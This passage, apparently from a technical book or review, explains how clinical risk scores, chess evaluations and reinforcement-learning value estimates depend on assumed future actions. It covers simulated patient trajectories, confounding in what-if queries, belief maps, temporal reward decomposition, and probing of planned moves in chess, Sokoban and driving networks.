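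To estimate a risk, the user runs the simulation S times, counts the n futures that contain the outcome, and divides n by S. *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), a commentary from Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI), gives the example of a patient who returns to hospital in 60 of 100 simulated futures. The estimated risk is 60%, but that is only a frequency among simulations. To find out whether 60% of such patients really return, somebody has to test the model's calibration.

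### From 256 futures to an explanation

The simulated futures can show which later actions a risk rests on:

1. Choose the actions that matter to the user, and add a group for futures that contain none of them.
2. Simulate many futures from the patient's record.
3. Group the futures by the first of these actions that occurs.
4. Report how common each group is and how often it ends in the outcome, with the sampling error.
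5. Show a typical future from each group.

Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis display did something similar with 100 real past patients in place of simulated ones.

In an invented example, a 78-year-old man is in hospital with pneumonia. A model simulates his next seven days 256 times, and he dies in 32 of those simulations, so his predicted risk of dying within seven days is 12.5%.

| First relevant action | Futures | Deaths | Risk of death (95% range) | A typical future |
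| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move to intensive care | 160 (63%) | 8 | 5% (3–10%) | Needs more oxygen on day 1, goes to intensive care, returns to the ward on day 5 |
| Comfort care only | 16 (6%) | 12 | 75% (51–90%) | Kidneys fail on day 2, doctors stop active treatment on day 3, dies on day 4 |
| Neither | 80 (31%) | 12 | 15% (9–24%) | Gets antibiotics on the ward, goes home on day 6 |
| All futures | 256 | 32 | 12.5% (9–17%) | |

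The doctor can see from the table that the 12.5% score is based on a good chance that the patient will get intensive care, so it no longer applies to this patient if no bed is free. The family can also see that more than a third of the simulated deaths follow a decision to stop active treatment.

The standard error of a share p among n futures is √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 2 percentage points for the overall risk but 11 for the comfort-care group, which has only 16 futures. Halving the standard error takes four times as many futures. The ranges in the table cover only sampling error. If the model is wrong about what intensive care achieves, that mistake affects all 256 futures, and running more will not correct it.

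The typical future should be a random member of its group or the one closest to the group's average. A hand-picked, vivid death would stay in readers' minds and distort how they read the rest of the table.

Whole futures also show the need for a treatment separately from the doctors' response to it, whereas a single treatment probability combines the two. Suppose the man's oxygen level falls sharply in 128 of the futures, and he then goes to intensive care in 120 of those. He also goes there in 40 of the other 128. The simulated doctors therefore send him to intensive care in 94% of the futures where his oxygen falls sharply and 31% of the others, and a user can compare those figures with the practice on their own ward. Users can also read the order and combination of treatments from the futures in the same way.

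The rows do not show what each action would achieve for this man. In simulated futures, as in real ones, doctors choose comfort care for patients who are already dying, so the difference between 75% and 5% is mostly confounding. The "neither" group is also distorted because it includes futures in which he dies before anyone can move him.

Rare actions are another difficulty. If doctors take an action for one such patient in 500, there is a 60% chance that none of the 256 futures contains it. About 50,000 futures would yield 100 examples, but all of them would be based on the few real patients who received that treatment. In *EveryQuery*, Chandak, Kondas and colleagues criticise simulation as computationally demanding and too noisy for rare events. Their model takes a patient's history and a question about one event within a given period, and answers it without simulating any futures. It could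 presumably estimate the chance of a treatment too, but the user would have no futures to group.

### A changed blood test that also changes the doctors

Akagi and colleagues used their model to simulate how patients would have fared with different test results. They took 195 admissions for COVID-19 in 2023, a year not in the training data, and edited one fact at a time. In the 183 admissions with a recorded level of creatinine, the kidney marker, they raised that level by 1, 3 or 5 milligrams per decilitre and simulated 256 seven-day futures for each admission.

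Simulated deaths rose with higher creatinine, and the use of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, fell. The p-values for the three increases ranged from 0.011 to below 0.0001 for deaths and from 0.059 to 0.0002 for remdesivir. Both changes match medical knowledge, because patients with poor kidney function do worse and guidelines at the time advised caution in giving them remdesivir.

So changing one input changed both the illness and the doctors' response to it. The extra deaths could come from failing kidneys, from withholding the drug, or from both, and we can't tell which from the death rate alone. In another experiment, Akagi and colleagues raised C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and both deaths and remdesivir use increased. Judging the drug by comparing its use with deaths would make it look protective in one experiment and harmful in the other.

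Grouping the futures by remdesivir makes it possible to separate illness from response. Akagi and colleagues did not do this, so the numbers here are invented:

| Creatinine in the record | Futures with remdesivir | Deaths with it | Deaths without it | All deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 50% | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Raised | 10% | 16% | 24% | 23.2% |

Raising the creatinine adds 13.2 percentage points to the risk. If only the illness changed, the risk would be the death rates from the second row weighted by the treatment shares from the first: 0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 24% = 20%. The illness therefore accounts for 10 points of the increase, and the doctors' response for the other 3.2. Changing the response first gives 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.6%, so the response accounts for only 1.6 points and the illness for 11.6. The results differ because the drug prevents more deaths among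 sicker patients, so it is more honest to report both splits. The calculation needs no new simulations, but confounding can still distort it, because if doctors give the drug to only 10% of patients, those patients may be unusual in other ways.

Akagi and colleagues compare the simulated rates with the rates among the real patients. Comparing the simulated rates with those from simulations of the unedited records would be safer, because a model that generally predicts too many deaths would then do so in both sets of simulations.

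Akagi and colleagues found that increasing patients' ages by up to 15 years had no consistent effect on the length of their simulated hospital stays. They suggest that this is because regulations often kept even mild COVID-19 cases in hospital for a set period. If so, the simulated stays reflect an infection-control policy and would be wrong once that policy ended.

The model treats an edited creatinine value as a real measurement, so when the value is raised, it predicts the course of a patient with worse kidneys. The experiment therefore estimates what to expect for a patient whose result comes back higher while every other entry in the record stays the same. It does not estimate the effect of a clerk typing the wrong value, which would leave the patient's kidneys the same and could change only the doctors' decisions. Patients whose creatinine is 5 points higher but whose other tests are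 the same may also be very rare.

### How closely simulated treatment matches real treatment

An explanation of this kind is only as good as the simulated doctors. In the largest published check from a single hospital, *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026), Akagi, Seki and colleagues from the same Tokyo group tested a related model on 7,907 patients admitted in 2023. They cut off each patient's record at noon on each day in hospital, up to day 30, which gave 103,579 starting points. They simulated 256 futures of up to seven days from each one, about 26.5 million in all. Each set of 256 took about 8 seconds.

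Across the 293 drugs that make up 90% of orders, the simulated frequencies closely matched the real ones, with a correlation above 0.98. That is weak evidence about individual patients, since a model can predict the right frequency for every drug but the wrong patients. Better evidence comes from the three treatments for which each patient's predicted probability was checked: red cell transfusions, platelet transfusions, and drugs against MRSA, a resistant bacterium. At every horizon from one to seven days, the number of patients who received each treatment was close to the number predicted.

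The researchers trained the model further on records from 2022 alone, to fit it to recent practice, and tested it in the same hospital a year later. The test therefore shows that the model can reproduce one hospital's recent practices. The records also contain no entries for procedures such as ventilation, so the simulated futures cannot include them.

Akagi and colleagues present the simulated futures as explanations, because a clinician can read the simulated course of a patient who dies and look for likely causes. This is an advantage over a score alone, but one course out of 256 is weak evidence unless the reader knows how common such courses are.

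A model can also get every frequency right and still misrepresent the doctors' policy. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2025), in *Limits of Generative Pre-Training in Structured EMR Trajectories with Irregular Sampling*, trained two models on records of HIV treatment and of low blood pressure in intensive care. Both models reproduced the distribution of each variable, including the treatments, but not the relations between variables. A policy describes such relations, like the one between blood pressure and the drugs that raise it. However, the models were tiny, and the researchers had deliberately removed visits from the training data. The Tokyo model preserved the relations between laboratory tests, but its study reports no such check for treatments.

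Epic, which made the sepsis model that Kamran and colleagues tested, has the largest dataset. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) describe Epic's latest timeline model in *Curiosity-0826-4B*. The model has 4.3 billion parameters and was trained on the records of 172 million patients. In one test, they sampled adults' hospital stays, emergency visits and office visits, 5,000 of each. For each one, they gave the model the patient's history up to the start of the stay or visit and generated 20 versions of what followed. A prediction counted as correct only if the exact drug or procedure appeared in the real record. The table compares the model's AUPRC with that of a baseline that repeats entries from the patient's past.

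| Type of encounter | Drug orders, model | Drug orders, baseline | Procedures, model | Procedures, baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital stay | 0.635 | 0.367 | 0.657 | 0.326 |
| Emergency visit | 0.552 | 0.262 | 0.617 | 0.272 |
| Office visit | 0.320 | 0.265 | 0.640 | 0.319 |

For drugs in office visits, the model does only slightly better than assuming that patients get what they got before. That is a problem for long-range risks such as QRISK3's, which depend on doctors starting new drugs in those visits. AUPRC also doesn't measure calibration, so we can't tell from these figures whether, when a drug appears in 30% of patients' simulated futures, 30% of those patients go on to get it. The model simulates drug orders, but not whether anyone gave the drug.

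Another weakness of Epic's procedure is that futures can run out of space before they reach the end of the period. The researchers extend them a few times and then discard those that are still unfinished, unless they already contain the outcome. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that this removes more of the futures with many recorded events, which will often be those with the most treatment. In the pneumonia example, if half of the 152 futures in which the man survives after intensive care were discarded, his predicted risk would rise from 12.5% to 17.8%, and the share of futures with intensive care would fall from 63% to 47%. An explanation should therefore give the number of discarded futures, which was two in the large Tokyo study.

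### Usual care and what-if questions

Several reviews from 2026 warn against assuming that timeline models can answer any question about treatment just because a user can type in a drug and simulate what happens next. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, note that most of these models place treatments and outcomes in a single stream, so they learn the biology of the disease mixed with the way hospitals work. Even a blood test carries information about the doctor who ordered it. They cite a study of 272 common tests in two hospitals, which found that for 86% of the tests, simply having the test ordered was associated with survival. A simulation of usual care therefore does not show how the disease would develop untreated.

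Fan and colleagues distinguish four levels of use: forecasting under usual care, forecasting after a stated action, comparing actions for the same patient, and planning treatment. They stress that each level adds assumptions that accurate forecasts under usual care cannot confirm. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, also distinguish forecasts of what will happen from estimates of what would happen under another treatment. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, add that realistic output does not prove that a model has learned how actions change a patient's course.

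To answer a what-if question, the user fixes the actions and lets the model generate only the rest:

P(future | do(plan)) = Πₜ P(lₜ | past, plan so far)

The doctors' factor has dropped out, as it did in Tang and colleagues' formula for traffic. Statisticians call the resulting average the g-formula, which extends standardisation to a series of decisions. It is correct if the data meet the conditions for a prediction under intervention and the model has learned the remaining factors correctly. Otherwise, as Fan and colleagues note, the simulation reproduces past habits in choosing whom to treat.

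Some developers claim more than this. *EHR-MPC* (2026) describes a system for planning sepsis treatment, which inserts the proposed drugs into the record and generates the rest. The paper calls the result a counterfactual trajectory. *EHRWorld* (2026) presents a model that separates the patient's state from the treatments, and describes the modeled process as fully causal. The separation shows which entries a user can set, but it cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for treatment.

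Other researchers have been more careful. Akagi and colleagues did not simulate alternative treatments, because they considered the methodological problems unresolved. Epic's model predicts HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, 60 to 120 days after a change in diabetes drugs, with an average error of 0.73 percentage points. Nagarathnam and colleagues say that such a forecast does not estimate the effect of changing the drug.

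Long plans quickly leave the range of past practice. If each day's step in a seven-day plan is one that doctors would have taken half the time, fewer than 1% of comparable patients followed the whole plan. Changing only part of a treatment can also leave that range. Fan and colleagues describe an audit of 945,707 hours of intensive care in which some settings of a dialysis machine always occurred together. The audit also found that changing one ventilator setting moved the predicted state less than replacing all the settings with those of a comparable patient, so a doctor who edits one setting might wrongly conclude that ventilation makes little difference.

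### When an inserted action counts as evidence

Inserting an action can also change what the model predicts about the patient's condition *before* the action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to explain the problem. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings of the expert, which don't show what the expert knew. In every recording, the opened box contains the prize.

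Now the model has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. But in its data, opening box 1 means that the prize is in box 1, so it predicts a prize with certainty. The true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If θ is the location of the prize, a the choice and o the result, the two calculations are

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1 for the prize

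P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ) = ½ for the prize

with both sums over θ. The first updates the belief about θ after the choice, which makes sense only if whoever chose knew θ.

The same thing can happen with a drug. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain record have resistant bacteria, and that doctors learn this by phone before the result reaches the record. They give a reserve antibiotic to 90% of these patients and to 5% of the others. Among patients who receive the drug, 30% of those with resistant bacteria die, as do 5% of the others. If every patient with this record received it, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% would die. But when a user adds the drug to the record, the model estimates an 82% chance of resistant bacteria, because 82% of past patients who received the drug had them. It therefore predicts a 25% risk of death. The simulated futures will tend to include laboratory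 results that confirm the resistance, so the user will see a coherent story about a patient who needed the drug.

This is confounding again, but a timeline model carries the false inference into every later entry, and each further inserted action can add to it. Futures generated without inserted actions do not have this problem. In those futures, the drug appears for 22% of patients, 82% of them have resistant bacteria, and 25% die. These figures correctly describe past practice. The simulated doctor's choice is good evidence about the patient because the real doctors knew about the bacteria. Grouping futures by action is therefore a sound way to explain the assumptions behind a score, even where inserting the same action would give a wrong answer.

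A user can check for the problem by looking at something the action cannot have caused, such as whether the bacteria were resistant before the patient took the antibiotic. If such resistance appears in 20% of the ordinary futures but 82% of those with the inserted drug, the model has treated the drug as evidence of resistance. One possible remedy is to insert the drug only after the model has written the laboratory result, which keeps the share at 20%. This works only for facts that eventually reach the record, and it puts entries in an order the model has rarely seen.

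Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion shrinks when the observations are rich enough to reveal what the expert knew. More complete records should help, and Epic's latest model has added blood pressure and weight. But records often omit a family's wishes or how ill a patient looks. Ortega and colleagues also show that a model can be trained to treat actions as interventions, but this requires counterfactual error signals as well as the factual ones that ordinary recordings supply.

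In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues give the same delusion as a reason predictive models can fail when people turn them into agents. They also identify a related failure, predictor-policy incoherence, which arises when a model generates a whole sequence of actions. A model that accurately forecasts what good doctors will do is therefore not necessarily safe for a hospital to follow as if it were one of them.

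## Finding the expected actions behind a value estimate

In a hospital, a model makes the prediction and a doctor acts on it, but many reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward, do both. They calculate a *value estimate*, a prediction of the total reward they will collect if they keep following their policy, and use it to choose their next action. The estimate therefore assumes a policy for its own user, the agent.

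The value has the same form as the risk scores in earlier sections. If s is the current state and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a there, then

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for taking action a now and r₁, r₂, … are the rewards for the steps after it. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Q specifies only the next action and assumes the policy is followed afterwards, much as the risk of "vaginal delivery for the next hour" assumed the hospital's usual practice for the rest of the labour.

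A value estimate can be accurate for the agent that made it but wrong for anyone else, because it assumes particular later actions. Those actions can change when a car hands control back to its driver halfway through a manoeuvre, or when a person plays a move that a chess engine recommends and then chooses the following moves without it.

### What a chess score assumes

A chess engine gives each position a score, traditionally in pawns. In Stockfish, a score of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, according to its FAQ. The developers fitted this scale to games that Stockfish played against itself, with 60 seconds per game and 0.6 seconds extra per move. They add that the real chance depends on the opponent and the time available, and that a player with a negative score can still beat a weak opponent. The score therefore gives the chance of winning if both sides play as Stockfish did in those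 games.

Suppose a player can choose between a sacrifice and a quiet move. The sacrifice wins by force if the player then finds five difficult moves in a row, and loses otherwise. The engine finds all five, so its estimate is 1 point for the sacrifice and 0.75 for the quiet move (a draw is worth half a point). A person who finds each difficult move 80% of the time will find all five in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of games. If the same person can expect 0.65 points from the quiet move, following the engine's recommendation roughly halves their expected score.

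Fitting the scale to games between people helps only on average. The resulting curves rise less steeply, so a one-pawn lead corresponds to a smaller chance of winning. But two positions with the same score still get the same chance, even if any sensible move keeps the advantage in one and only a single obscure move keeps it in the other. Distinguishing them would require an action model of human play. Engines usually display the best line of moves they have found for both sides, so a player can check whether they would have found those moves, but an opponent can leave that line at any point.

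The score also combines different results. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that until July 2019, the engine Leela Chess Zero used a single number that counted a draw as half a win. A value of 0.5 could therefore mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. A player who needs a win in the last round would want to know which. The developers then switched to predicting wins, draws and losses separately.

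### Two routes with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proved that a value can leave the expected course of events open. In their example, an agent moves up or down, and then up or down again. Only the last move earns a reward:

| | Then up | Then down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First up | 2 | 1 |
| First down | 1 | 2 |

There is no discounting, so the starting state and both first moves have a value of 2. An observer who sees only this value cannot tell whether the agent will go up twice or down twice. Yau and colleagues point out that training a second model on the behaviour of earlier agents would not help, because agents with the same values can take different routes.

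The theorem concerns explanations based on values alone, in environments with several optimal policies. Yau and colleagues state it for *any* such environment, but their proof is a single example, which shows only that no method can work every time. If two optimal policies differ only in states that the agent will never reach from its current state, its route is still unambiguous. Their conclusion that no method applied after training could produce these explanations is also too broad, because such a method may have access to more information than values.

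An observer who knows the environment can often recover the missing information. If the reward for going down twice were 1.9, there would be only one optimal policy. An observer with the agent's full table of values could then pick the best action in each state, look up where it leads, and trace the whole route. In the original example, the observer would also need to know how the agent breaks ties. If it tosses a coin, the observer should expect it to take each route half the time. An observer who has the agent itself can run it many times and group the results, as with simulated patient records.

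Examining a network's internals may also help. A network that outputs only the number 2 could still represent the upper route in its calculation, and the theorem does not rule out finding it there.

### A map of expected visits

Running an agent forward shows what it will do, but its value estimate may be based on different events, because it comes from past experience that may be too limited or may come from an environment that has since changed. Yau and colleagues therefore record, during training, which future events went into each value, in what they call a *belief map*. For each state and action, the map H(s, a) gives the expected number of visits to every state–action pair from then on, with later visits discounted like rewards.

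Their main example uses Q-learning, a standard method that updates a table of values after every step. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, where a* is the action with the highest value. The two updates are

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old estimate. The term 1(s, a) is 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 for every other pair. Each step updates the map and the value estimate at the same rate and with the same assumption about the next action, but the map counts visits instead of adding up rewards.

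If R(x, b) is the reward for action b in state x, the map is *consistent* with the value when

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, b] · R(x, b)

with the sum over all pairs of x and b. Yau and colleagues prove that this holds after every update if the reward depends only on the state and action and both tables start at zero. The equation is true at the start because both sides are zero, and each update changes both sides equally.

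In the two-route example with a learning rate of ½, the first time an agent goes up twice, the value of its second move rises from 0 to 1. The map for that move now contains half a visit, which multiplied by the reward of 2 gives the value of 1. After many repetitions, the value approaches 2 and the map approaches one full visit. The maps for the two possible first moves then both give a value of 2, but one contains visits in the upper half and the other in the lower half.

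The reason to trust a belief map is that it was built from the same updates as the value. Consistency with the value doesn't make a map correct, since after the first update the two agree even though both are half of what they should be. It doesn't identify the right map either, because a map of the lower route would also multiply out to the value of the upper one.

Those updates can also assume a policy that the agent does not follow. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value, a*, at every later step. But Yau and colleagues' agents sometimes acted at random to explore while training, and in blackjack they still did so 5% of the time at the end of training. The values and maps don't account for these random actions.

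In the blackjack experiments, the researchers trained an agent on 500,000 games of a simplified version in which the player can only take a card ("hit") or stop ("stick"). When the player held 10 and the dealer showed 7, the map for hitting showed that the agent would keep hitting until it had a high total, with a peak at 20 because all the face cards count as 10.

Another agent learned from a small, fixed stock of past experience and played badly. In a game where the player held 7 and the dealer showed 5, its map for hitting contained too many visits to "bust", a total above 21. Yau and colleagues say this is why the agent stopped taking cards too early. No single card can take a total of 7 above 21, so the predicted busts must have come from cards the agent would take later. Simulating the game with a fair deck would have shown how often the agent actually went bust, but not the overestimate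 that made it cautious.

The guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace the tables, because networks start from random weights and the two sides of the equation differ from the beginning. Yau and colleagues trained a second network to produce the maps, and the results looked reasonable in a game about driving a taxi, but they warn that such a map could misrepresent an agent's intention. The maps can also become too large. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, or 3,000 pairs, so a complete set of maps contains nine million numbers. A complete table is impossible for chess. Yau and colleagues suggest instead mapping a few concepts that people understand, such as whether a piece will become pinned.

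### Splitting the value by time

A smaller addition is to show *when* the agent expects its rewards. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single value with a list of the next N expected rewards, plus one entry for everything later. The list adds up to the ordinary value, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, but you can't recover the list from the total.

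The paper's example is a drone with a discount factor of 0.95. If it flies up, it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points after four steps, for a value of 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26. If it flies down, it collects a 1-point coin at each of four steps, for a value of 3.52. The values are close even though the plans are quite different. The table compares the drone with the two-route example.

| What the user sees | Two routes: up / down | Drone: up / down |
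| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 2 / 2 | 3.26 / 3.52 |
| Value by time step | 0, 2 / 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 / 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 |
| Map of visits | Upper half / lower half | Path to the chest / path along the coins |

The time split explains the drone's choice by showing that the coins come sooner. It can't distinguish the two routes, because both give the same rewards at the same times. In general, a user has to infer the actions from the split, which requires knowing what earns a reward.

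Towers and colleagues train the first entry in the list to match the reward that the agent actually receives. They train each later entry to match the preceding entry in the next state's list, because a reward expected in five steps should be expected in four once the agent has taken one. When they trained only the total, the network did not learn the right split, which is expected because every list with the correct sum fits equally well.

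They tested the method by retraining existing agents on three Atari video games. With a list of 25 rewards, the new agents scored slightly higher than the old ones: 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders, and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pacman. The method therefore does little harm to performance, but the lists describe the retrained agents, which may not play exactly like the originals.

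In one Space Invaders position, the list showed a likely reward after 6 steps, another after 15, and later ones spread over several steps each. Rewards in that game come from shooting aliens, so the value depended on the agent making two well-timed shots soon and some less certain ones later. Because these agents' rewards were limited to a single point, a user can read each expected reward as the probability of getting it.

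*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) extends the split to any outcome the user chooses. Its method estimates the expected outcome at each future step, or the probability if the outcome is an event. The event can be one of the agent's own later actions, such as braking, which gives the user an action model for the agent. The method works on an already trained agent without access to its code. This is consistent with Yau and colleagues' theorem because the method learns from recorded steps in the environment and the agent's choices, not from the agent's values alone. It can also compare the chosen action with one the agent rejected.

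An explanation of this kind can cover only a limited number of steps, H. If every outcome lies between −1 and 1, later steps contribute at most γᴴ / (1 − γ) to the value. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, which Towers and colleagues used for Atari, a 40-step explanation leaves out up to 67 of a possible 100 points. It would take 459 steps to bring that maximum below 1 point. Towers and colleagues' extra entry at least shows how large the remainder is.

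Ruggeri and colleagues criticise an earlier method for showing only the most likely future, which in an uncertain environment can omit most of what might happen. Their own averages can also mislead. If a car is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its average position at that moment is the obstacle itself. Separate probabilities for "left" and "right" avoid this, but over several steps they do not show which actions go together. The separate treatment probabilities in intensive care had the same problem.

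### Why the features behind a value can all score zero

Shapley values are a common way to explain reinforcement learning agents. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) argue that people who use them often don't say what they are explaining: the agent's *behaviour* (why it takes an action), the *outcome* (how much reward it gets as a result) or the *prediction* (the estimate of that reward).

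They illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives the distance to the destination as 10 miles, but the route to the left is equally long. The sign changes the car's behaviour by making it turn right, but it doesn't affect the outcome, because either turn earns 8 points. It also lowers the prediction, because someone who knows that the car is 10 miles away will predict 8 points, while someone who doesn't know where it is will predict the average of 8.5.

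Tic-tac-toe shows how an explanation of a value estimate can leave out the actions the estimate assumes. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected reward is zero in every position. Beechey and colleagues consider a position where the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. The Shapley values for the *prediction* are correctly zero for all nine squares, because no square changes the estimate. But the estimate is zero only because the agent will block. A person who took over, saw a value of zero and no important squares, and moved elsewhere would lose on the opponent's next turn. The pneumonia score concealed the need for intensive care in the same way.

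The explanation of the *outcome* does reveal the danger, and gives the most weight to the opponent's two squares. To calculate it, Beechey and colleagues hide some squares from the agent, let it act as it would on average given only the visible ones, and calculate the resulting reward. They hide squares only in the current position, and the agent follows its normal policy in all others. The explanation therefore shows how much the reward depends on choosing the right action now. If the agent could safely wait one move before blocking, the explanation might not reveal the danger.

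### Reading planned moves inside a chess network

If a network works out its later actions in order to choose the next one, researchers may be able to read those later actions from its activations. In recent studies, researchers do this with probes, then change the activations to test whether the network uses what the probes find.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela. Leela normally combines this network with a search through possible continuations, but the researchers used it without the search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each selected puzzle had a single best line of at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply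 and the player's next move.

A simple probe predicted from the network's activations which square the player's *next* move would land on, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers made a small change to each board that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered board. Replacing the activations for the landing square of the player's second move, in one of the middle layers, reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average (from 50% to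 37%).

They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square where the later move lands back to the square where the first move lands. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

These interventions are good evidence that the network's choice of move depends on a later move of its own, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that the interventions do not show that the network compares several lines. They also do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. The network's second output estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing, and shares most of the calculation with the choice of move. The experiments measured only the choice of move, so they do not show whether the value estimate uses the same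 later moves.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to lose, and concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead even in the choice of move. A probe might therefore find a sound plan inside a network that is about to play a different move.

### Changing the plan of a Sokoban agent

Evidence from the puzzle game Sokoban goes further, because researchers could write a different plan into the agent and watch it carry that plan out. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one permanently stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that was given neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. For each square of the board, the researchers trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next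 enter the square, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also output "never".

Together, the answers usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded paths became more accurate, which suggests the agent was still computing its plan during those steps.

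They then built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. During play, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength. In the network's last layer, the results were:

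| What the researchers redirected | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random patterns for the agent's own path varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so the comparison for boxes is more reliable. Probes detected the new route in the agent's activations soon after the change, so it is less likely that the patterns merely repelled the agent from certain squares.

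This agent would also be good for testing whether a value estimate depends on a plan. If longer routes bring less reward, switching the agent to the long route should lower its value estimate by about the reward lost to the extra steps. In the interventions they report, Bush and colleagues measured the route the agent took, not its value estimate.

### Probing driving models

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, applied the approach to three driving models, two trained by imitating recorded traffic and one by reinforcement learning. Unlike the planners that take a candidate path as an input, these models contain no explicit plan, so the researchers trained probes to read where the car and the vehicles around it would be one to four seconds later. The probes divide the surroundings into squares 12.5 metres wide, which is wider than three traffic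 lanes, so a decoded plan may not show a lane change.

Jeon and colleagues examined probe readings before simulated collisions for the reinforcement-learning model and one of the imitation models. The signal for the area right around the car became clearly stronger only in the last second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres. Until then, a user who read the car's decoded plan could have found nothing wrong with it, because the model barely represented the vehicle that made the plan dangerous.

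The researchers also changed what the models represented about another vehicle. In some scenes, they moved its predicted position into the car's path to see whether the car's plan would adapt. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan would improve. The decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one imitation model, 40 of 64 for the other, and 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model. Only 34 of these 181 cases tested corrections, so there is little evidence that better predictions lead to better plans.

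The Sokoban agent took the new route, but in the driving experiment the researchers only read the changed plan with another probe and did not have the car drive it. The experiment shows that the models' representation of other vehicles affects their representation of their own path, but a car could steer differently from the path the probe decodes.

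## When the prediction changes the action it assumed

A published risk score can change the policy that it assumes. Doctors read the score and then decide whom to treat, so the probability of each action depends on the announced risk p as well as on the patient's findings x. After the announcement, the risk is

R(p) = Σₐ P(a | x, p) · P(Y | x, a)

A prediction p is *self-consistent* if R(p) = p, meaning that it still holds after people have acted on it. The formula assumes that the announcement affects the outcome only through the listed actions and that there is no confounding.

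### One treatment and two kinds of user

Suppose patients have a 40% risk of death without a treatment and a 10% risk with it, and users give the treatment with a probability equal to the announced risk. If the announced risk is p, the death rate is R(p) = (1 − p) × 0.4 + p × 0.1 = 0.4 − 0.3p. When the announced risk is 40%, 40 of every 100 patients get the treatment and the death rate is 28%. When it is 10%, the death rate is 37%. The only self-consistent announcement is 0.4 / 1.3, or about 31%, because it equals the death rate it leads to.

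Now suppose users treat everyone whose announced risk is at least 20% and nobody else, much as British guidelines recommend statins from a fixed level of risk. Announcing a risk of 20% or more then leads to a death rate of 10%, and announcing a lower risk leads to a death rate of 40%, so no announced risk can match the death rate that results.

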